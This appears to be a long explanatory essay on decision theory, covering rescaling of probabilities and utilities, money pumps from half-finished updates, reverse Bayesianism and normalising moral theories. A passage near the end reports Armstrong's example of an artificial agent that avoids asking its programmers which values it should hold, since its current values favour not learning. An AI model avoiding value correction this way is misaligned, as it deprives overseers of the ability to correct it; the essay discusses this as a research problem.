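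Both factors in the denominator are positive, because the new probability of A, P(A) × (cU(A) + d), has to be above 0, and likewise for B. Since ad − bc is also positive, the new difference has the same sign as the old one.

### Left World and Right World

Abram Demski gives a small example of such a change. He credits Jeffrey and Bolker with having the idea first, Vladimir Nesov with observing in 2009 that probability and utility can be mixed in different ways and still express the same preferences, and Scott Garrabrant with the geometry. Garrabrant draws each proposition as an arrow with horizontal coordinate P and vertical coordinate Q, so the arrow's slope is the proposition's utility. Rotating all the arrows together keeps their slopes in the same order as long as no arrow passes the vertical.

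A traveller has to choose between a left path and a right path, and thinks two worlds are equally likely. In Left World, the left path leads to a golden city (utility 1) and the right path to badlands full of bandits (−1). In Right World, the right path leads to a fairly nice village (0.5) and the left path to a nasty swamp (−0.5). Jeffrey's theory also requires probabilities for the traveller's own acts, so we assume the traveller is equally likely to take either path in each world. Each of the four combinations of world and path then has probability 0.25. Going left has utility 0.25 and going right has −0.25.

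Rotating the arrows by 30 degrees anticlockwise sets a and d to 0.866, b to 0.5 and c to −0.5. The new probabilities add up to 0.866, so we divide P′ and Q′ by that number, which doesn't change their ratio.

| World and path | Old probability | Old utility | New probability | New utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left World, left path | 0.25 | 1 | 0.106 | 3.73 |
| Left World, right path | 0.25 | −1 | 0.394 | −0.27 |
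| Right World, left path | 0.25 | −0.5 | 0.322 | 0.06 |
| Right World, right path | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.178 | 1.51 |

Going left now has utility 0.97 and going right has 0.29, so the traveller still goes left. (Demski puts the gap between the two paths in Right World at 0.9 after the rotation, but it is 1.45. The gap in Left World is 4.)

Under the new beliefs, each world still has probability 50% overall, but the traveller's path is now evidence about which world it is. The probability of Left World is only 25% if the traveller goes left and 69% if the traveller goes right. Probability has shifted from good outcomes to bad ones, which compensates for the new utilities exaggerating the good end of the scale.

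Adding a third path with utility 0.3 in both worlds shows how the two effects balance. It beats going left by 0.3 to 0.25 on the old numbers and by 1.06 to 0.97 on the new ones. But suppose the traveller reasonably believes that choosing a path can't change which world this is, and gives each world 50% whichever path it takes. With the new utilities, going left would then be worth half of 3.73 plus half of 0.06, or 1.9, and the traveller would wrongly choose it over the third path. The rotation is safe only for an agent that uses probabilities conditional on its own acts. Many decision theorists think agents shouldn't do this, because an act can be good evidence for a desirable state of affairs without helping to cause it. Broome accepts this objection when the theory is used to make decisions, but defends Jeffrey's theory as an account of how good the prospects are.

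### How much freedom is left

A rotation of 45 degrees would make the arrow for the golden city vertical. Its probability would be 0 and its utility undefined, and any further rotation would make the probability negative. Even a 30-degree rotation can produce negative probabilities. It multiplies each proposition's probability by 1 − 0.577U, where U is the proposition's old utility, so a destination with utility 2 would get a negative probability.

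This freedom disappears if utilities are unbounded in both directions, because the factor cU + d has to be positive for every proposition. If c is above 0, a bad enough proposition makes the factor negative, and if c is below 0, a good enough one does. So c must be 0, which means the probabilities are unique and the utilities can change only in their unit and zero point.

If utilities are unbounded in one direction only, we can always replace them with bounded ones without changing the agent's preferences. Suppose the worst utility is 0 and there is no upper limit. We can replace each utility U with U/(1 + U), and multiply each probability by 1 + U before rescaling the probabilities to sum to 1. Utilities of 1, 10 and 1,000 become 0.5, 0.91 and 0.999, and no utility can reach 1. Broome concludes that an unbounded utility function need not mean that anything is extremely desirable. He also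 notes that it is hard to say what is special about preferences that are unbounded in both directions. They can't have a best or a worst proposition, but some preferences with a bounded representation also lack these.

We can fix the zero of utility by giving utility 0 to a tautology, a proposition that is true in every world, such as "either it rains or it doesn't". The new probability of A is then P(A) × (1 + cU(A)), so of the four letters, only c matters beyond setting the unit and zero of utility. One extra fact about the agent is enough to determine c. For instance, if the traveller regards reaching the golden city and reaching the badlands as equally likely, then 1 + c must equal 1 − c, so c is 0.

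Other theories get such facts from a richer set of preferences. In *A representation theorem for a decision theory with conditionals*, Bradley (1998) extends Jeffrey's theory by having the agent also rank conditionals, which are sentences of the form "if this, then that". The probabilities are then unique, and the utilities are fixed up to a choice of unit and zero.

### Where the zero goes after learning

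Savage suggested to Jeffrey a natural reading of giving the tautology utility 0. A proposition's desirability is how welcome the news of its truth would be, and the tautology gets 0 because "either it rains or it doesn't" isn't news. But on this reading, the desirability of every other proposition depends on what the agent already believes.

Suppose surviving the day is 100 units better than dying. If your chance of surviving is 50%, survival has desirability 50 and death has −50, since the probability-weighted average has to be 0. If your chance is 99.9%, survival has desirability 0.1 and death has −99.9. Learning that you will survive is hardly news in the second case, and once you are certain of it, survival has desirability 0.

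That is a problem for David Lewis's 1988 argument against the thesis that a rational person desires a proposition exactly as much as she believes it to be good. Lewis assumed that learning a proposition doesn't change its desirability, a condition now called Invariance. In 2014 Orri Stefánsson pointed out that Invariance conflicts with Jeffrey's theory, which Lewis had used to frame his argument. If every proposition has desirability 0 once you learn it, and learning it doesn't change its desirability, then every proposition had desirability 0 to begin with.

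In *A note on the scaling of desirability*, Schwarz replied that the contradiction comes from mixing two scales. Take two equally likely worlds with utilities 1 and −1, and let the agent learn that it is in the second. If we hold the utilities of the worlds fixed, the proposition it has learned still has desirability −1, and Invariance is true. But the second world is now the only one left, so the tautology also has desirability −1. To keep the tautology at 0, we have to add 1 to every value, and Invariance fails. Schwarz compares arguing over which scale is correct to arguing over whether temperature is really in Celsius or in Fahrenheit, and notes that Jeffrey had made much the same point in 1977.

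Richard Bradley had already defended the moving zero in *Conditional desirability*, with an argument that Schwarz retells in dollars. Suppose A and B are independent and each is worth $5 to you, so that having both is worth $10. Supposing B is already true, you would presumably pay $5 for A, because you already have the other $5. If the zero stays in place, A given B has the desirability of "A and B", which is 10. If the zero moves up to B, it has 10 − 5 = 5, which matches what you would pay. Schwarz grants this, but observes that the natural answer is 10 if we ask how happy you would be to find yourself with A, given B. He recommends leaving the zero where it is, mainly so that people don't switch scales halfway through an argument.

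The shift adds the same constant to every option, so it doesn't affect what the agent chooses. It does affect Lewis's argument, because the thesis he attacked equates desirabilities with probabilities, and the zero of a probability is fixed. Bradley and Stefánsson (2016), in *Desire, Expectation, and Invariance*, therefore still reject his argument for relying on Invariance. In a 2015 draft, *Desire, Expectation and Invariance*, they say, like Schwarz, that Invariance fails because of how Jeffrey's theory normalises desirability. They add that the agent's ranking of the worlds needn't change when it learns something.

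### Inseparable or only underdetermined

Nesov argued from the symmetry between P and Q that probabilities are half of preference, and that in general we can't choose an agent's starting probabilities without considering its values. Part of his case is that some probabilities don't fit an agent's preferences, whatever utilities we pair them with. Suppose an agent prefers a to b and b to c, but would rather learn "b or c" than "a or c". If the three are equally likely, no utilities can explain this, because replacing b with a must raise the average utility. But if the probabilities of a, b and c are 0.1, 0.5 and 0.4, utilities of 10, 8 and 0 can explain it. "B or c" is then worth 4.44 and "a or c" only 2, because "a or c" turns out to be c 80% of the time.

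The example shows that preferences carry information about probabilities, but it doesn't show that there is no separate fact about what the agent believes. *The Representation of Beliefs and Desires Within Decision Theory* (1997), a dissertation on Jeffrey's theory, treats the lack of uniqueness as a problem of evidence, because observed behaviour doesn't settle what people believe and want. That reading seems better, given how little it takes to remove the freedom in Jeffrey's theory. One can also argue for the laws of probability from what makes a set of beliefs consistent, without mentioning preferences.

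Zynda's *Representation Theorems and Realism About Degrees of Belief* raises a difficulty that extra preferences can't remove. Even when the probabilities are unique, we can describe the same agent as having degrees of belief that aren't probabilities. If we multiply each probability by 9 and add 1, rain and sun both go from 0.5 to 5.5. We then value an act by multiplying each utility by the new number and subtracting the utility once. Act A comes to 5.5 × 10 − 10 = 45 and act B to 5.5 × 8 − 8 = 36. These are nine times the original 5 and 4, and every choice stays the same. Zynda suggests that only what such descriptions share can be real, and many philosophers take this to mean that an agent's beliefs amount to an ordering of events from less to more likely. He also sees talk of probability and utility as a device for interpreting preferences.

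*Realism and Representations in Decision Theory* replies to this by comparing probability to length. Engineers usually add the lengths of rods, but they could write each length x as 10^x and multiply instead. The rods' lengths would not change, and nobody would infer that only their order was real. Similarly, Zynda's numbers are the old probabilities in a different notation, with a different rule for combining them. On this view, beliefs are psychological quantities that help to cause preferences, and two descriptions are equivalent only if they preserve the separate roles of belief and desire.

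Moving a factor from utility to probability fails that test. In Zynda's version, each new number depends only on the old one it replaces. But when we made the agent 90% sure of rain, an outcome with utility 8 ended up with 4.44 if it rained and 40 if it didn't, so no rule that uses only the old utility could produce both numbers. *Realism and Representations in Decision Theory* therefore counts the 50% agent and the 90% agent as having different minds, though they make the same choices.

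Observing how the two agents respond to evidence wouldn't distinguish them either. Suppose a barometer points to rain on 80% of rainy days and 20% of sunny ones. When it points to rain, the first agent weighs A at 0.5 × 0.8 × 10 = 4 and B at 0.5 × 0.2 × 8 = 0.8. The second weighs A at 0.9 × 0.8 × 5.56 = 4 and B at 0.1 × 0.2 × 40 = 0.8. Someone who thinks that probabilities only summarise preferences will say the agents never differed, but someone who thinks that beliefs are real will say that the first expects rain five days in ten and the second nine, so in a place where it rains every other day, the second overestimates the chance of rain.

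## What goes wrong when utilities are updated one at a time

So far, the agent has changed all its utilities in a single step. But an agent with many utilities may have to update them one at a time, and it may have to make a choice before it finishes.

Suppose the agent means to multiply all its utilities by 3. Outcome A has utility 6 and outcome B has 10, so the agent prefers B. If it updates A first and has to choose before updating B, it compares 18 with 10 and takes A. If it updates B first, it compares 6 with 30 and takes B, as it should. Once both are updated, the utilities are 18 and 30, and the agent prefers B.

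### When a half-finished update reverses a choice

Let a be the lower utility, b the higher one and k the factor, all greater than 0. If k is above 1, only updating the worse outcome first can cause a wrong choice, and it does so if ka is greater than b, which means k is greater than b/a. Here b/a is about 1.67, so a factor of 1.5 would not have changed the choice (9 against 10), but a factor of 2 does (12 against 10). If k is below 1, only updating the better outcome first can reverse the choice, and it does so if k is less than a/b. For example, halving B before A gives 5 against 6.

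There is a limit to how bad the wrong choice can be. Suppose k is above 1 and the agent chooses midway among any number of outcomes, all with positive utilities. The number it sees for the outcome it picks is at most k times that outcome's old utility. The number it sees for the outcome that is really best is at least that outcome's old utility. Since the agent picked the highest number,

k × u(chosen) ≥ u(best), so u(chosen) ≥ u(best) / k.

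With a factor of 3, the agent always gets at least a third of the utility it could have had. In the example it got 6 when it could have had 10, but it would also have chosen A over an outcome worth 17.9, which is almost the worst case. The same limit applies to gambles if no utilities are negative, because a partial update then multiplies a gamble's expected utility by a number between 1 and k.

Mistakes are most common when the outcomes have similar utilities. Suppose ten jobs have utilities from 10 to 19, and the agent triples them one at a time. Each updated job then has a utility of at least 30, while the others still have at most 19, so the agent picks the best job it has updated and ignores the rest. If it updates the jobs in random order, it picks the wrong job nine times out of ten after one update, and half the time after five.

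When k is above 1, the agent can avoid this by updating from the best outcome down, since each updated outcome then stays above all the outcomes still to come. But this order only protects choices between certain outcomes. With B at 30 and A still at 6, a 50% chance of B and otherwise nothing (utility 0) has an expected utility of 15, so the agent prefers it to A. On the old scale, the gamble's expected utility was 5, so the agent should prefer A. Denti's proof shows that no order solves the problem in general, because the half-updated utilities aren't a positive affine transformation of the old ones, so some choice between gambles has to change.

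### Tripled from where?

Both the condition for a reversal and the limit on the loss depend on where the scale's zero is. The agent's preferences don't determine the zero, since we can add any constant to all its utilities without changing its choices. Each row of this table describes the same preferences between A and B before the update.

| Constant added beforehand | A | B | Choice after tripling only A | Choice after tripling only B |
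|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 10 | A (18 against 10) | B (6 against 30) |
| −5 | 1 | 5 | B (3 against 5) | B (1 against 15) |
| −13 | −7 | −3 | B (−21 against −3) | A (−7 against −9) |
| 94 | 100 | 104 | A (300 against 104) | B (100 against 312) |

Subtracting 5 makes both orders safe, and subtracting 13 makes it dangerous to update B first instead of A.

Multiplying a utility by k multiplies its distance from zero by k. If the zero is at z on the original scale, an outcome with utility u moves to z + k(u − z), which is ku + (1 − k)z. When the agent updates every outcome, the last term is the same for all of them, so it cancels when they are compared. When the agent updates only some outcomes, only those get the extra constant. So "triple the utility of A" has a definite meaning only once the zero is fixed, for example by saying "triple the amount by which A is better than staying at home".

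The guarantee of a third has the same weakness. By wrongly choosing A, the agent can lose up to (k − 1) times A's distance from zero, which is 12 units if A has utility 6 but 200 if we first add 94. Getting a third of the best outcome's value is reassuring only if zero has a specific meaning, such as getting nothing.

### Paying to swap and paying to swap back

Sometimes a series of choices serves people badly even though each choice seemed to suit their concerns. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* calls this a dynamic choice problem, and updating utilities one at a time can cause it.

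Suppose the agent owns B and can swap it for A, or back again, for a small fee. Each fee lowers its utility by 1 on the old scale and by 3 on the new one. Midway through the update, A is at 18 and B is still at 10, so the agent pays to swap. When the update finishes, B is at 30 and A is at 18, so it pays to swap back. It owns B again but has paid two fees, which takes it from 10 to 8 on the old scale.

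Decision theorists call someone in this position a money pump. Like the agent that violated transitivity, ours has paid to end up where it started. But its preferences aren't cyclic at any one moment, so each update can make it pay for only one round trip.

A money pump is weak evidence of irrationality if the agent didn't know what was coming. Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, therefore requires that the agent know the whole series of offers in advance. Such an agent can reason backwards from the last choice. It sees that if it swaps B for A now, it will later pay to swap back and end up with B minus two fees. It would rather keep B and pay nothing, so it refuses the first swap.

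Someone can still exploit an agent that looks ahead. Suppose the agent owns A when the update is half finished, and it knows that someone will offer it B for A at no charge once the update is complete. It will accept that offer, but by its current utilities the trade would be a drop from 18 to 10, so it pays now to have the offer cancelled. It has then paid to keep A, which it could have kept for free by refusing the offer, even though B is better. Gustafsson uses a similar trick against agents that look ahead and have circular preferences. The agent pays the exploiter up front to avoid the choices that would follow.

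*Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990) discusses a principle of the economist Peter Hammond that rules out this behaviour. Under this principle, if two sequences of decisions offer the same possible consequences, acceptable behaviour should lead to the same consequences in both. Our agent violates it, because whether it ends up with A or B depends on when it is asked. Such principles also matter to the foundations of expected utility, and *Rationality and dynamic consistency under risk and uncertainty* investigates how far the independence axiom follows from more basic conditions on behaviour in sequences of choices.

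### Benefits on the new scale, costs on the old

An agent can also make this mistake within a single outcome, if it adds up the outcome's utility from parts. Suppose a medical treatment's benefit adds 5 and its pain and inconvenience subtract 8. The total is −3, so the agent should refuse the treatment. But if it triples the benefit and decides before tripling the pain and inconvenience, the total is 15 − 8 = 7, and it accepts.

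If the agent has multiplied only the benefits by k, it accepts any deal whose cost is less than k times its benefit. It is no longer guaranteed at least 1/k of the value of the best option, because it may accept a deal with negative value when refusing would have given it 0. It can lose up to k − 1 times the benefit on each bad deal, and the losses add up. A hundred treatments like this one would lose it 300 units on the old scale. If the agent updates the costs first, it rejects some good deals instead. With k = 3, for example, it turns down a deal with a benefit of 10 and a cost of 6, because it now counts the cost as 18.

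This can happen even if the agent updates its whole list of outcomes at once, because it may store the costs somewhere else, as it did with the price of the weather forecast. But a larger benefit isn't always a mistake. If the patient's illness has got worse, the treatment may really be worth 15 on the old scale, and then the agent is right to accept it.

### A lag or a change of mind

Utilities of 18 for A and 10 for B could mean that the agent hasn't finished updating, or that it has come to want A more than it used to. If the update is unfinished, the agent wanted B all along, because utilities of 6 and 10 describe the same preference as 18 and 30, while 18 and 10 describe a preference the agent never had. If the agent has changed its mind, 18 and 10 are correct, and a later rise in B's utility to 30 would be a second change of mind.

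A real change of mind can also cost money. Pettigrew (2018), in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, imagines that a friend has spare tickets for two musicals, *Hamilton* and *In the Heights*. In the morning you prefer *Hamilton*, so you pay a little for that ticket. By the afternoon you prefer *In the Heights*, so you pay again to switch to a ticket you could have had for free that morning.

Pettigrew argues that this doesn't make you irrational, because you had no particular reason to expect that pair of offers, and no other preferences would have served you better in every situation. If you had preferred *In the Heights* all day, you would have avoided both payments, but if the morning's choice had been final, you would have chosen the musical you actually liked less at the time.

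Pettigrew contrasts this with somebody who is 90% sure that Andi is under five feet tall but only 40% sure that Andi is under six feet. This person will accept a pair of bets that together lose at least £5 whatever Andi's height. He thinks the person has a good reason not to hold these beliefs even if nobody ever offers the bets. Averaged over all the bets the person might face, some consistent set of probabilities does better than these beliefs, however tall Andi is. We can take that average because a pound won is worth the same throughout. In the case of the musicals, the person choosing ranks the results differently in the morning and in the afternoon, so there is no single standard to average by.

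An agent with an unfinished update resembles the person making bets more than the theatregoer. Its preferences are the same before and after the update, so we can judge everything it does in between by one standard. By that standard, an agent that kept its old numbers would do at least as well in every decision, and better in some. So it's fair to call the delay a defect, while Pettigrew's defence of the theatregoer seems right. Gustafsson agrees that there seems to be nothing irrational about revising one's preferences, and he keeps preferences fixed throughout his own money pumps.

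According to Lotito, in *Dynamic inconsistency in choice and different models of dynamic choice*, the study of inconsistent choice over time began with people whose preferences change for outside reasons and who face no uncertainty. But *Changing Tastes and Effective Consistency*, by Selden and Wei, gives conditions under which people with changing tastes end up with the same plan whether or not they take the changes into account, and act as if their tastes had never changed.

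### Comparing one person's utilities at two times

If you expect your preferences to change, you may want your decisions to take account of your later preferences as well as your present ones. You then have to put the two sets of utilities on one scale. In Pettigrew's example, Aneri is choosing between becoming a police officer and a conservation officer. She currently assigns utility 3 to police work and 5 to conservation. Her values will stay the same if she takes the conservation job, but if she joins the police, she will come to value conformity more and will then assign police work utility 10.

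Suppose she gives her present and future selves equal weight. Police work scores (3 + 10)/2 = 6.5 and conservation scores (5 + 5)/2 = 5, so she joins the police. Halving all her utilities as a police officer wouldn't change any choice she made as one, but it would reduce the 10 to 5 and the score for police work to (3 + 5)/2 = 4, so she would choose conservation instead. Multiplying the utilities of only one of her selves is a partial rescaling, even if it applies to every outcome that self considers.

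The choice of zero matters here too. Subtracting 4 from all her utilities as a police officer would lower the score for police work to 4.5. A constant added to every option normally cancels, but this one counts only if she joins the police, because otherwise that future self never exists. Aneri therefore needs to fix both the unit and the zero before she can compare her two selves.

Pettigrew points out that she can't use eating chocolate ice cream, for example, as something she will value exactly as much as before, because the full outcome is eating it as a police officer, and she will value that more than she does now. He suggests comparing differences instead. Suppose her present utilities for two other outcomes are 7 apart, and as a police officer she judges that police work has risen in her estimation by the same amount. Its new utility is then 3 + 7 = 10. Two judgements of this kind,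 about outcomes that her later self doesn't value equally, fix the whole later scale. She has to remember how strongly she used to feel, but she doesn't have to know how strong any desire is in absolute terms.

### Agents that can prevent the update

An agent has good reason to finish an update that only rescales its utilities and leaves its preferences the same, but if it prefers A now and expects the update to make it prefer B, it has a reason to stop the update.

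Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents*, discusses this problem for agents that learn their values as they go. In his deliberately silly example, an agent thinks it equally likely that it should value cakes or deaths. It can bake one cake or cause three deaths, and it can ask its programmers which it should value. If it doesn't ask, it causes three deaths, which it currently values at half of 3, or 1.5. If it asks, it is equally likely to end up baking one cake (currently worth 0.5) or causing three deaths (currently worth 1.5), for an average of 1. Not asking is better by its current values, so it doesn't ask and doesn't learn which it should value.

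The opposite problem can arise from a rescaling that changes no preferences. Suppose our agent can decide whether to triple its utilities. It will get B in either case, but B will count as 30 if it triples them and 10 if it doesn't. An agent that compares these numbers directly will give something up to have its utilities tripled, and gain nothing in return. Armstrong suggests a correction for agents that switch from one utility function to another. When it switches, the agent subtracts the utility it expects under the new function and adds the utility it would have expected under the old one. In our example it subtracts 30 and adds 10, which leaves B at 10 and A at −2. B is still 12 units ahead, as it should be after tripling, but the agent no longer gains or loses by switching.

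This correction also works when the new preferences are really different. But it makes the agent stop caring about what it will want later. Armstrong notes that the agent would sacrifice anything it might value in the future for a tiny gain according to its present values.

### Preventing the reversals

The simplest remedy for a lag is to update everything at once. The agent can write the new list separately and keep using the old one until the new one is complete. Waiting does no harm, since both lists lead to the same choices. As with any global rescaling, the agent also has to adjust its thresholds, the prices of information and its logit precision to match.

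If the agent can't wait, it can label each number with its scale. A is at 18 on the new scale and B is at 10 on the old one, so the agent divides 18 by 3 to get 6 and correctly finds that B is better. Like "Celsius" or "Fahrenheit", the label has to fix the zero as well as the unit. If the new scale were 3u + 20, A would be at 38, and the agent would have to subtract 20 before dividing. Aneri would still have to work out how her two scales line up before she could write the labels.

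The agent could also adopt a plan, before the update starts, to keep B and refuse every swap. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson examines six versions of the idea that people can escape money pumps by sticking to their plans, and rejects them all. If people stick to a plan they would now prefer to abandon, they are choosing against their own preferences. If adopting the plan changes their preferences, they escape only by giving up the preferences in question. And if they stick to the plan because they care about keeping to plans, it is hard to see why an old decision should matter once the reasons for it have gone.

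These objections apply to the theatregoer but are much weaker against an agent that knows its update is unfinished. That agent prefers B the whole time, so keeping to the plan means acting on its preference and ignoring an outdated number. But the plan doesn't cover options the agent hadn't thought of. The agent also has to make the plan before the update starts. A plan made midway would be to take A and never swap back, which saves the second fee but leaves the agent with the worse outcome permanently.

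The agent could also store each outcome's position between two reference points instead of its level. If the worst outcome is at 4 and the best is at 10, then A, at 6, is a third of the way up. To triple the scale, the agent has to change only the reference points. Storing the ratio of B to A isn't enough, because that ratio depends on where zero is set.

Even then, the agent can go wrong if it stores the fixed points as two separate levels. If it triples the 4 first, the worst outcome is at 12 and the best is still at 10, so every preference is reversed until the agent triples the 10 as well. It is safer to store the bottom of the scale, 4, and the distance to the top, 6. The distance stays positive whichever number changes first, so every intermediate stage is a positive affine transformation of the original utilities. An outcome added later can have a position above 1 or below 0, so the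 agent doesn't have to move the fixed points to fit it in.

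## New outcomes and scales that are reset

An agent may discover an outcome better or worse than any it had considered. Suppose it assigns utility 0 to Amsterdam, 0.75 to Bangkok and 1 to Cardiff, and then hears about Dubrovnik, which has utility 2 on the same scale. The agent could leave Dubrovnik at 2, or it could halve every utility so that the best outcome is at 1 again. Halving puts Bangkok at 0.375 and Cardiff at 0.5.

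The agent can rescale in the same way when it discovers an outcome below the bottom of the scale. If it also learns of a dreadful resort at −1, it can add 1 to each original utility and divide by 3. The resort is then at 0, Amsterdam at 0.33, Bangkok at 0.58, Cardiff at 0.67 and Dubrovnik at 1.

Renormalisation means resetting a scale by a rule such as "worst outcome 0, best outcome 1". For a single agent, it is a positive affine transformation, so it changes no choice as long as the same transformation is applied to all the old values.

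### Probabilities after a discovery

A new outcome also needs a probability. Conditioning can't supply one, because it only removes possibilities and redistributes their probability among the rest. When Columbus set out for India, he presumably considered arriving, turning back, and sinking. He can't have assigned a probability to finding a new continent if the idea had never occurred to him.

The example comes from Karni and Vierø (2010), in *Reverse Bayesianism*, which describes how an expected utility maximiser might adjust to such discoveries. In their model, a state specifies what every available act would lead to. With two acts and two possible consequences there are four states, and a third consequence raises the number to nine. They place two requirements on the agent:

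- Its ranking of gambles over the old consequences stays the same.
- If two options differ only in the old states, and match each other in all the new ones, their ranking stays the same too.

The agent's new utility function therefore extends the old one, apart from a possible change of unit and zero, and the old states' probabilities keep their ratios. Suppose the four old states had probabilities 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and the agent now gives the five new ones a total of 0.2. The old probabilities shrink to 0.32, 0.24, 0.16 and 0.08. If the agent later learns that none of the new states is the real one, conditioning divides these by 0.8 and restores the original numbers, which is why the theory is called "reverse Bayesianism".

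The theory doesn't determine how probable the new states should be. Karni and Vierø reply that ordinary Bayesian theory doesn't explain where an agent's first probabilities come from either.

The same rule covers two other kinds of discovery. When somebody invents a new act, each old state splits into several, and the pieces together keep the old state's probability relative to the others. An agent can also discover that something it had thought impossible is possible. For example, French doctors in Panama stood the legs of hospital beds in bowls of water to keep ants away, and mosquitoes carrying yellow fever bred in the bowls. Conditioning cannot raise a probability from zero, but reverse Bayesianism can, again by shrinking all the other probabilities in proportion.

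Dominiak and Tserenjigmid (2018), in *Belief consistency and invariant risk preferences*, proved that the requirement about gambles is redundant, because it follows from the other requirement and the usual axioms. Suppose two options match in the new states, but one gives one gamble in every old state and the other gives a different gamble in every old state. The requirement about options fixes their ranking. An expected utility maximiser ranks them only by which gamble is better, so the ranking of the gambles is fixed too.

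The requirement about options is easier to doubt, because a discovery is often evidence about old questions. Finding a continent in the way, for example, rules out sailing straight to India. Karni, Valenzuela-Stookey and Vierø (2020) generalise the theory to let a discovery eliminate some of the old states. Discoveries that eliminate no states can also be a problem. A traveller who finds out that a resort has a casino has some reason to think it's noisy at night, which should change the odds of a quiet night against a noisy one. The ratio rule seems right only when a discovery gives the agent no evidence about the old possibilities.

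### Adding two scales together

Resetting a scale to run from 0 to 1 stops being harmless once we add several utility functions together. Suppose somebody is equally confident in two moral theories. A popular proposal is that they multiply an option's value on each theory by their confidence in that theory, and choose the option with the highest total. But each theory's unit is arbitrary, so we can't just add the raw numbers. One remedy is to put both theories on a scale from 0 to 1 first.

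| Option | Value on theory 1 | Value on theory 2 | Total on 0–1 scales, without V | Total on 0–1 scales, with V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 10 | 4 | 1 + 0.4 = 1.4 | 1 + 0.04 = 1.04 |
| Y | 7 | 10 | 0.7 + 1 = 1.7 | 0.7 + 0.1 = 0.8 |
| W | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| V | 0 | 100 | | 0 + 1 = 1.0 |

Without V, Y beats X by 1.7 to 1.4. Once V becomes available, X wins with 1.04, against 1.0 for V and 0.8 for Y, even though each theory's comparison of X with Y is unchanged.

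X is 3 units better than Y on theory 1 and 6 units worse on theory 2, so X comes out ahead if the factor for theory 1 is more than twice the factor for theory 2. At first both factors are 1/10, so Y is ahead. V stretches the range of theory 2 from 10 to 100, which lowers its factor to 1/100 and puts X ahead of Y. Resetting a theory's scale wouldn't change the choices if that theory were used alone, but here it rescales only part of the total. The result is also perverse by the standards of theory 2, because the appearance of an option worth 100 leaves the agent with something worth 4 instead of 10.

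If the two columns belong to people instead of theories, the second person has a reason to lie. If she claims that V is worth only 10, her range stays at 10 and Y wins again. *Intertheoretic utility comparison* states more generally that if a way of setting scales doesn't let one party dictate and always yields results that can't be improved for one party without a loss to another, it is neither immune to lying nor independent of irrelevant alternatives.

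Changing the unit can similarly change a recommendation, even when no option is added. Wilson's *On the Variation of Max Regret* gives an example with two versions of a product. The first scores 20 for reputation and 2 for profit in euros, and the second scores 44 and 1. The only information the firm's software has about the firm's preferences is that a euro counts at least four times as much as a point of reputation. The software makes the two weights add up to 1, then recommends the version whose weighted score could trail the other's by less. In euros, the first version could trail by up to 4 and the second by up to 1, so the software recommends the second. In cents, the figures are about 19 and 100, so it recommends the first. The recommendation changes because making the weights add up to 1 rescales each possible set of preferences by its own factor, and those factors depend on the unit.

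### The case for equal scales

Despite this, there is a serious argument for 0–1 scales. In *Relative Utilitarianism*, Dhillon and Mertens (1999) weaken the conditions that the economist Kenneth Arrow placed on any method for combining individual preferences into a social ranking. They prove that the only method that satisfies the weakened conditions is to put everyone's utilities on a scale from 0 to 1 and add them up.

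The main condition Dhillon and Mertens weaken is independence of irrelevant alternatives. In Arrow's version, society's ranking of X and Y may depend only on how each person ranks X and Y, so it can't take into account how strongly anyone prefers one to the other. They drop the ban on using strength of preference.

Their answer to the objection about V is therefore that V is relevant. Dhillon and Mertens open with a quotation to this effect: if we have only people's preferences to go on, we can judge the strength of a preference between two things only by bringing in others. Bangkok's utility of 0.75, for instance, came from comparing it with Amsterdam and Cardiff. On this view, learning about V shows that the gap between X and Y matters little on theory 2.

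This is a good reply to anyone who wants to use strengths of preference without any other basis for comparing people. But it doesn't settle what V shows. V might mean that the gap between X and Y is small on theory 2, or that more is at stake on theory 2 than anyone had realised, and the preferences are the same either way.

Even if other options should count, it isn't obvious that only the best and the worst should. In *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord judge each method by whether it gives theories "equal say", meaning equal influence when the agent is equally confident in them. The choice of units can leave a theory with almost no influence. For example, total utilitarianism values the sum of everyone's wellbeing, while average utilitarianism values the average. If we set the units so that the two agree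 about worlds containing one person, the total view decides almost every real question, because real choices involve billions of people. If we make them agree about worlds with 10^100 people, the average view decides almost everything.

Amartya Sen and Andrew Sepielli each suggested an alternative to 0–1 scales to show that the choice of scale is arbitrary. Sepielli's rule equalises the distance between the mean option and the best one. We can test this on two mirror-image theories, one that rates nine options at 0 and a tenth at −10, and another that rates nine at 0 and the tenth at 10. The distance from mean to best is 1 on the first theory and 9 on the second, so Sepielli's rule gives the first nine times as much weight as the second. Sen's rule uses the distance from the worst option to the mean, and has the opposite bias.

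The 0–1 scale treats mirror images alike, but it can let a theory that someone barely believes decide what they should do. Suppose Sophie is 99% confident in a form of utilitarianism whose values run from ten billion lives of agony to ten billion happy lives, and 1% confident in an absolutist theory on which every act is either permissible or forbidden. A murderer comes to the door, and she can save her family by lying. When both theories are put on 0–1 scales, lying is as bad under absolutism as condemning ten billion people to lives of agony is under utilitarianism, so she must not lie. This is still true if her confidence in absolutism is only 0.000001%, because that fraction of ten billion is a hundred people, more than are in her family.

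MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord prefer to equalise the variance, which is the average squared distance of the options from their mean. Rare extreme options affect the variance less than the range, so Sophie's utilitarianism is no longer squeezed into the space between "permissible" and "forbidden". They also give two exact definitions of equal say, and under both, equal variance is the only method that follows from reasonable assumptions. They call their conclusion tentative, and they disagree among themselves about whether giving theories equal say reflects how the theories really compare or is only a workable compromise. A critic could add that theories, unlike people, can't be treated unfairly, so a theory on which little is at stake should have little influence.

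### Which options set the scale

Equal variance doesn't remove the problem with V. If we count all the available options equally, Y beats X by 4.10 to 3.36 before V appears. Afterwards V scores 2.41, X scores 2.38 and Y scores 1.84, so V wins and X now beats Y.

MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord reply that the scale shouldn't depend on which options are currently available. They distinguish narrow methods, which reset the scale for each decision, from broad methods, which set it once for all the decisions the agent might face. Narrow methods can't treat a lie as a minor matter for a utilitarian and a grave one for a Kantian. They also lead to cycles. Suppose somebody is equally confident in three theories, which rank three options A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B. When only two options are available, a narrow 0–1 scale gives 1 to the option each theory ranks higher and 0 to the other, so the choice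 comes down to a majority vote among the theories. A beats B by two to one, and B beats C and C beats A by the same margin, which leaves this person open to a money pump.

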